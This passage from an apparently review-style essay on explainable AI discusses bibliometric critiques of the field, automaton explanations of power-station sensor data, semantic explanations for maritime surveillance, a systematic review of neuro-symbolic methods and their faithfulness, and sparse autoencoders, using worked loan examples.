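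Berkouk and colleagues see the number of reviews as a sign that the field has not settled on a way to classify methods, because each review proposes its own competing classification. They think the reviews mainly help outsiders, such as regulators, companies and researchers from other disciplines, find their way around the field. The 2021 review fits this description fairly well, since its authors meant it as an introduction.

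They also found that nearly 60 of the 100 most-cited XAI authors had published nothing on deep learning before they took up XAI. Of the 100 most-cited authors in AI as a whole, only 10 appear in the XAI data, and only one is an author on any of the 100 most-cited XAI papers. Berkouk and colleagues conclude that XAI works as a shield, with its researchers answering critics and regulators while the core of AI research works on improving performance. They present this as a hypothesis about the field's collective effect and do not accuse anyone of intending it. The career figures also allow a more ordinary reading, because medicine is the second most productive discipline in XAI and doctors have good reasons of their own to want explanations.

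The arrival of outsiders is good for the review's argument, because people trained in data mining or logic are most likely to notice what XAI could borrow. But Berkouk and colleagues also criticise XAI researchers for producing new methods instead of consolidating existing ones, even after theoretical work showed that some popular methods can do no better than a random explanation in certain cases. Borrowing from two more fields could make this problem worse. Borrowing would help most if researchers also imported ways to test explanations and discard bad ones.

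### Automata in front of an audience

The 2022 paper on time series gives some idea of how well the authors' own approach works for users. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues worked with a power station that burns coal and gas. Its 377 sensors each took a reading every ten minutes for three years, and the team presented results for 92 sensors on one boiler. The aim was to describe the station's behaviour in a form that people could follow, not to explain a neural network.

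Each reading is a list of 92 numbers, one from each sensor. As in the LSTM method, k-means groups these lists into the states of an automaton. Suppose six successive readings, taken ten minutes apart, fall into groups 2, 2, 2, 5, 5 and 2. The resulting automaton has two states, with a loop on each and an arrow in each direction between them. It shows that the boiler moved between the states, but not when it moved or how long it stayed in each. The researchers therefore also "unfolded" the automaton into a path through time. In this example, the path would be state 2 for 30 minutes, state 5 for 20 minutes, then state 2 for 10 minutes.

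They showed four versions to 13 employees of two IT companies:

- the plain automaton
- the unfolded path with durations in figures
- the unfolded path with measures of how fast the sensor values were changing
- a strip of coloured rectangles whose size shows the duration of each state

Six of the employees worked with the station's data. They found the plain automaton unconvincing and the coloured strip the most interesting. The other seven developed websites and interfaces and had no experience of complex systems. They liked the plain automaton at first, but less as the number of states grew, and preferred the path with the extra measures. Respondents at both companies put the limit of intelligibility at 5 to 10 nodes. The automaton that Chraibi Kaadoud had earlier extracted from a network trained on electrical diagrams had 40 states.

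The evidence is weak, partly because the sample was small. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues define a representation as intelligible to the degree that an expert can predict how a change in one feature, such as a rising sensor value, would change the output. The questionnaire instead asked people which representation they found useful, so it measured their preferences, not their ability to make such predictions. The researchers also admit that they chose the measures and designed the representations without much involvement from the experts. Their conclusion that the method produces explainable and intelligible representations is too strong for these results. The results do show that the same automaton can suit one audience and fail with another.

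Fahed and Lenca have since returned to explainable AI with Matthieu Delahaye and Florent Castagnino, in a case study on explaining time series of urban safety data.

### Semantic explanation

Bollaert and Coppin offer a reason why a readable graph might not impress experts. They distinguish four elements in any explanation: the thing to be explained, the explainer, the person who needs the explanation, and the context. In the first wave of XAI, researchers concentrated on the thing to be explained and wrote mostly for technical teams. From about 2018, researchers in a second wave turned to the social sciences and to the explainer's task of presenting causes. Bollaert and Coppin propose a third wave that starts from the person who needs the explanation. They concede that the division is arbitrary and that the first wave never stopped.

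Their running example is a maritime surveillance system. A fishing boat from outside the EU sails at night near Italian waters and turns off its AIS transponder, which broadcasts its position, for a few hours. A pleasure boat later docks on an Italian island. The system raises an alert for people smuggling, and an operator asks why.

A first-wave method might show that the transponder gap contributed strongly to the alert. This is only a correlation, and the operator has to decide whether it means anything. Bollaert and Coppin call this decision the "last step" and point out that it depends entirely on what the operator already knows. A second-wave system could add a counterfactual explanation, such as that the alert would have been for possible illegal fishing if the two boats had not appeared to meet at sea. A semantic explanation would add that the boat was outside the known fishing grounds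 and that its route looks like an attempt to avoid coastal radar.

This is a problem for anyone who expects a symbolic form to be enough to explain a decision. The rule "transponder off → suspicious" is short, discrete and readable, but an operator can't judge it without knowing that fishing crews routinely turn off their transponders to hide good fishing grounds from competitors. An operator who knows this will still want to know how this gap in transmission differs from the routine ones. Bollaert and Coppin also cite the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models to support the view that human meaning is not a purely symbolic system.

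Bollaert and Coppin still use symbols. In their hybrid design, symbolic components handle facts and rules, such as ship registers, while neural networks process photographs and radio signals. In their "intrinsic" design, experts help to choose or constrain the network's internal representations so that these match concepts from their field. The same "semantic features" then feed both the classification and the explanation, which should reduce the risk that the explanation does not match the classification. Both designs draw on research about knowledge as well as on representation learning, which is close to what the review recommends, although Bollaert and Coppin reach this position through different reasoning.

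They offer a proposal without testing it on users, and no maritime expert has validated its fictional scenario. Research on similar systems also gives some grounds for caution. Concept bottleneck models make a network predict human concepts first and then base its decision on them. In their 2026 review, Stan and colleagues note that these models cannot recognise anything outside the predefined set of concepts and can suffer from "concept leakage", in which the concept values carry additional information. For example, a network might learn to output 0.62 or 0.64 for "suspicious gap" depending on the time of year. The explanation would mention only the gap, even though the season also affected the decision.

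### A systematic review of 273 studies

Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano provide the broadest evidence on the part of the review's recommendation that concerns knowledge. They searched four databases (Embase, IEEE Xplore, Scopus and Web of Science) for English-language papers that combined terms for symbols or knowledge with terms for neural networks and explainability. From about 50,000 records, they kept only papers in highly ranked journals and conferences. Software then sorted 3,749 reports into 58 topics and picked 535 representatives, using a score that weighted a paper's difference from others slightly more than its closeness to the centre of its topic. The researchers included 262 of these after assessing the full texts, and added 11 that experts had suggested during peer review.

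Stan and colleagues divide the 273 studies by the point at which symbols enter. The loan network from earlier can illustrate each class.

| Class | Studies | When symbols enter | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge extraction | 79 (29%) | after training, with the network unchanged | a list of rules imitates the network's decisions |
| Knowledge injection | 71 (26%) | during training | training penalises the network if a higher income lowers the score |
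| Hybrid systems | 123 (45%) | in every decision | a network detects payment arrears and a written rule decides |

The software favoured diversity, so the percentages describe the selected studies and may not match the whole field. The trend over time is probably more informative. Between 2020–2022 and the period from 2023 to June 2025, the number of extraction studies, the class that includes Chraibi Kaadoud's LSTM method, stayed about level (37 and 35), while injection studies rose from 18 to 42 and hybrids from 46 to 69. Researchers are increasingly building knowledge into their models instead of extracting it afterwards.

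Researchers have therefore moved roughly in the direction the 2021 review recommended, although nothing suggests they did so because of it. The popularity of this approach also doesn't show that it produces better explanations.

A narrative review can also include relevant papers that a keyword search would miss. Stan and colleagues give the example of a 2020 paper by Koh and others on concept bottlenecks, which is central to the subject but may have only weak links to terms like "symbolic" or "logic".

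### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reaches its output. Stan and colleagues report that each class has its own problems with faithfulness.

Extracting rules from a network is difficult because fidelity and simplicity conflict. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the extracted rules and the network agree. Compact rules often achieve high fidelity on tabular data like the bank's. With images, or with representations that mix many things together, the rules either become too numerous to read or cover only a small part of the network's behaviour.

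Rules can also have high fidelity overall but low fidelity for a small group. Suppose that a short rule list agrees with the loan network on 960 of 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 96%. If 40 of the applicants are self-employed and the rules disagree with the network on 30 of them, fidelity for that group is only 25%. Stan and colleagues warn that global rule lists may overlook minorities in this way. They therefore want researchers to report coverage and stability along with fidelity.

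Knowledge injection usually works by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = task loss + λ × rule violation

Suppose the network gives applicant D a score of 0.43 at an income of 31,000 euros and 0.40 at 33,000. This breaks the rule that more income should never count against an applicant. If the bank measures the violation by the drop in the score, 0.03, then with λ = 10 it adds 0.3 to the loss. Training will tend to remove the drop, but the penalty is soft, so it does not guarantee that the network follows the rule for every applicant. Only a constraint built into the architecture can guarantee that. A larger λ makes the network follow the rule more closely but can reduce accuracy if the rule is wrong or incomplete. Even if the network always followed the rule, D would learn that a higher income cannot hurt, but not why the bank refused the loan.

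Hybrid systems explain their decisions most faithfully, because the reasoning they display is part of how they decide. If a system applies a written rule to refuse everyone in arrears, the arrears are the reason for the refusal. But a neural network still has to find the arrears in the account data, and it might misclassify a disputed phone bill as an unpaid one. The trace would then faithfully record a decision based on that error, without showing how the error arose. Some hybrids also lose a few percentage points of accuracy on real-world data.

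These differences matter in practice because American credit rules require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when they use complex algorithms. Stan and colleagues note that extracted rules translate easily into the standard reason codes. But a rule with low fidelity would produce an official-looking reason unrelated to the decision.

### Evidence from users

Stan and colleagues found that researchers evaluate symbolic explanations in very different ways and seldom test them on people. This is a serious gap, because the main argument for symbols is that people can understand them. Whether people understand a set of rules also depends on its size, its logical form and how it groups and names things.

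The most direct support for the review's advice comes from a 2021 study, cited in the review, in which Confalonieri and others showed that linking an extracted explanation to an ontology can make the explanation easier to understand. This benefit comes specifically from knowledge representation and concerns people rather than benchmark results. The study does not establish that the translated explanation stays faithful to the model.

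### Sparse autoencoders

Stan and colleagues describe the alignment of human concepts with a network's representations as often the bottleneck. Successful systems usually get by with a small vocabulary of concepts that suits the task. In representation learning, researchers have also approached the problem from the other end, by asking which features a trained network has already formed. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites a hidden representation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. A common version minimises

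‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where h is the hidden representation, ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and fᵢ is the strength of feature i. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards using few features.

Applicant A's hidden representation was (0.91, 0.07, 0.64). Suppose the autoencoder has learned one feature with the pattern (1, 0, 0.7) and another with the pattern (0.05, 0.35, 0.05). Then 0.9 times the first plus 0.2 times the second equals A's representation, and all other features can stay at zero. An analyst can look up which applicants activate the first feature most strongly. If nearly all of them had overdrawn accounts, the feature may represent overdrawn accounts.

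In *TimeSAE*, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) apply sparse autoencoders to black-box models of time series, the kind of data that the power station produces. They object that most existing methods explain a model only on data like those it was trained on. The automata from Chraibi Kaadoud's LSTM had a related weakness, since they contained only transitions that occurred in the recorded sequences. The 2021 review recommends using techniques from representation learning to make black boxes more transparent, and Oublal and colleagues do this with sparse autoencoders, but this is no evidence that the review influenced them.

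Sparse autoencoders still require domain knowledge, because their features come without names and a domain expert has to name them. An engineer might recognise a feature as the start-up of a boiler where a data scientist would see only a rising curve. The name could still be wrong, and a researcher would have to alter the feature, as with the loan officers' concept of temporary trouble, to check that the model uses it.
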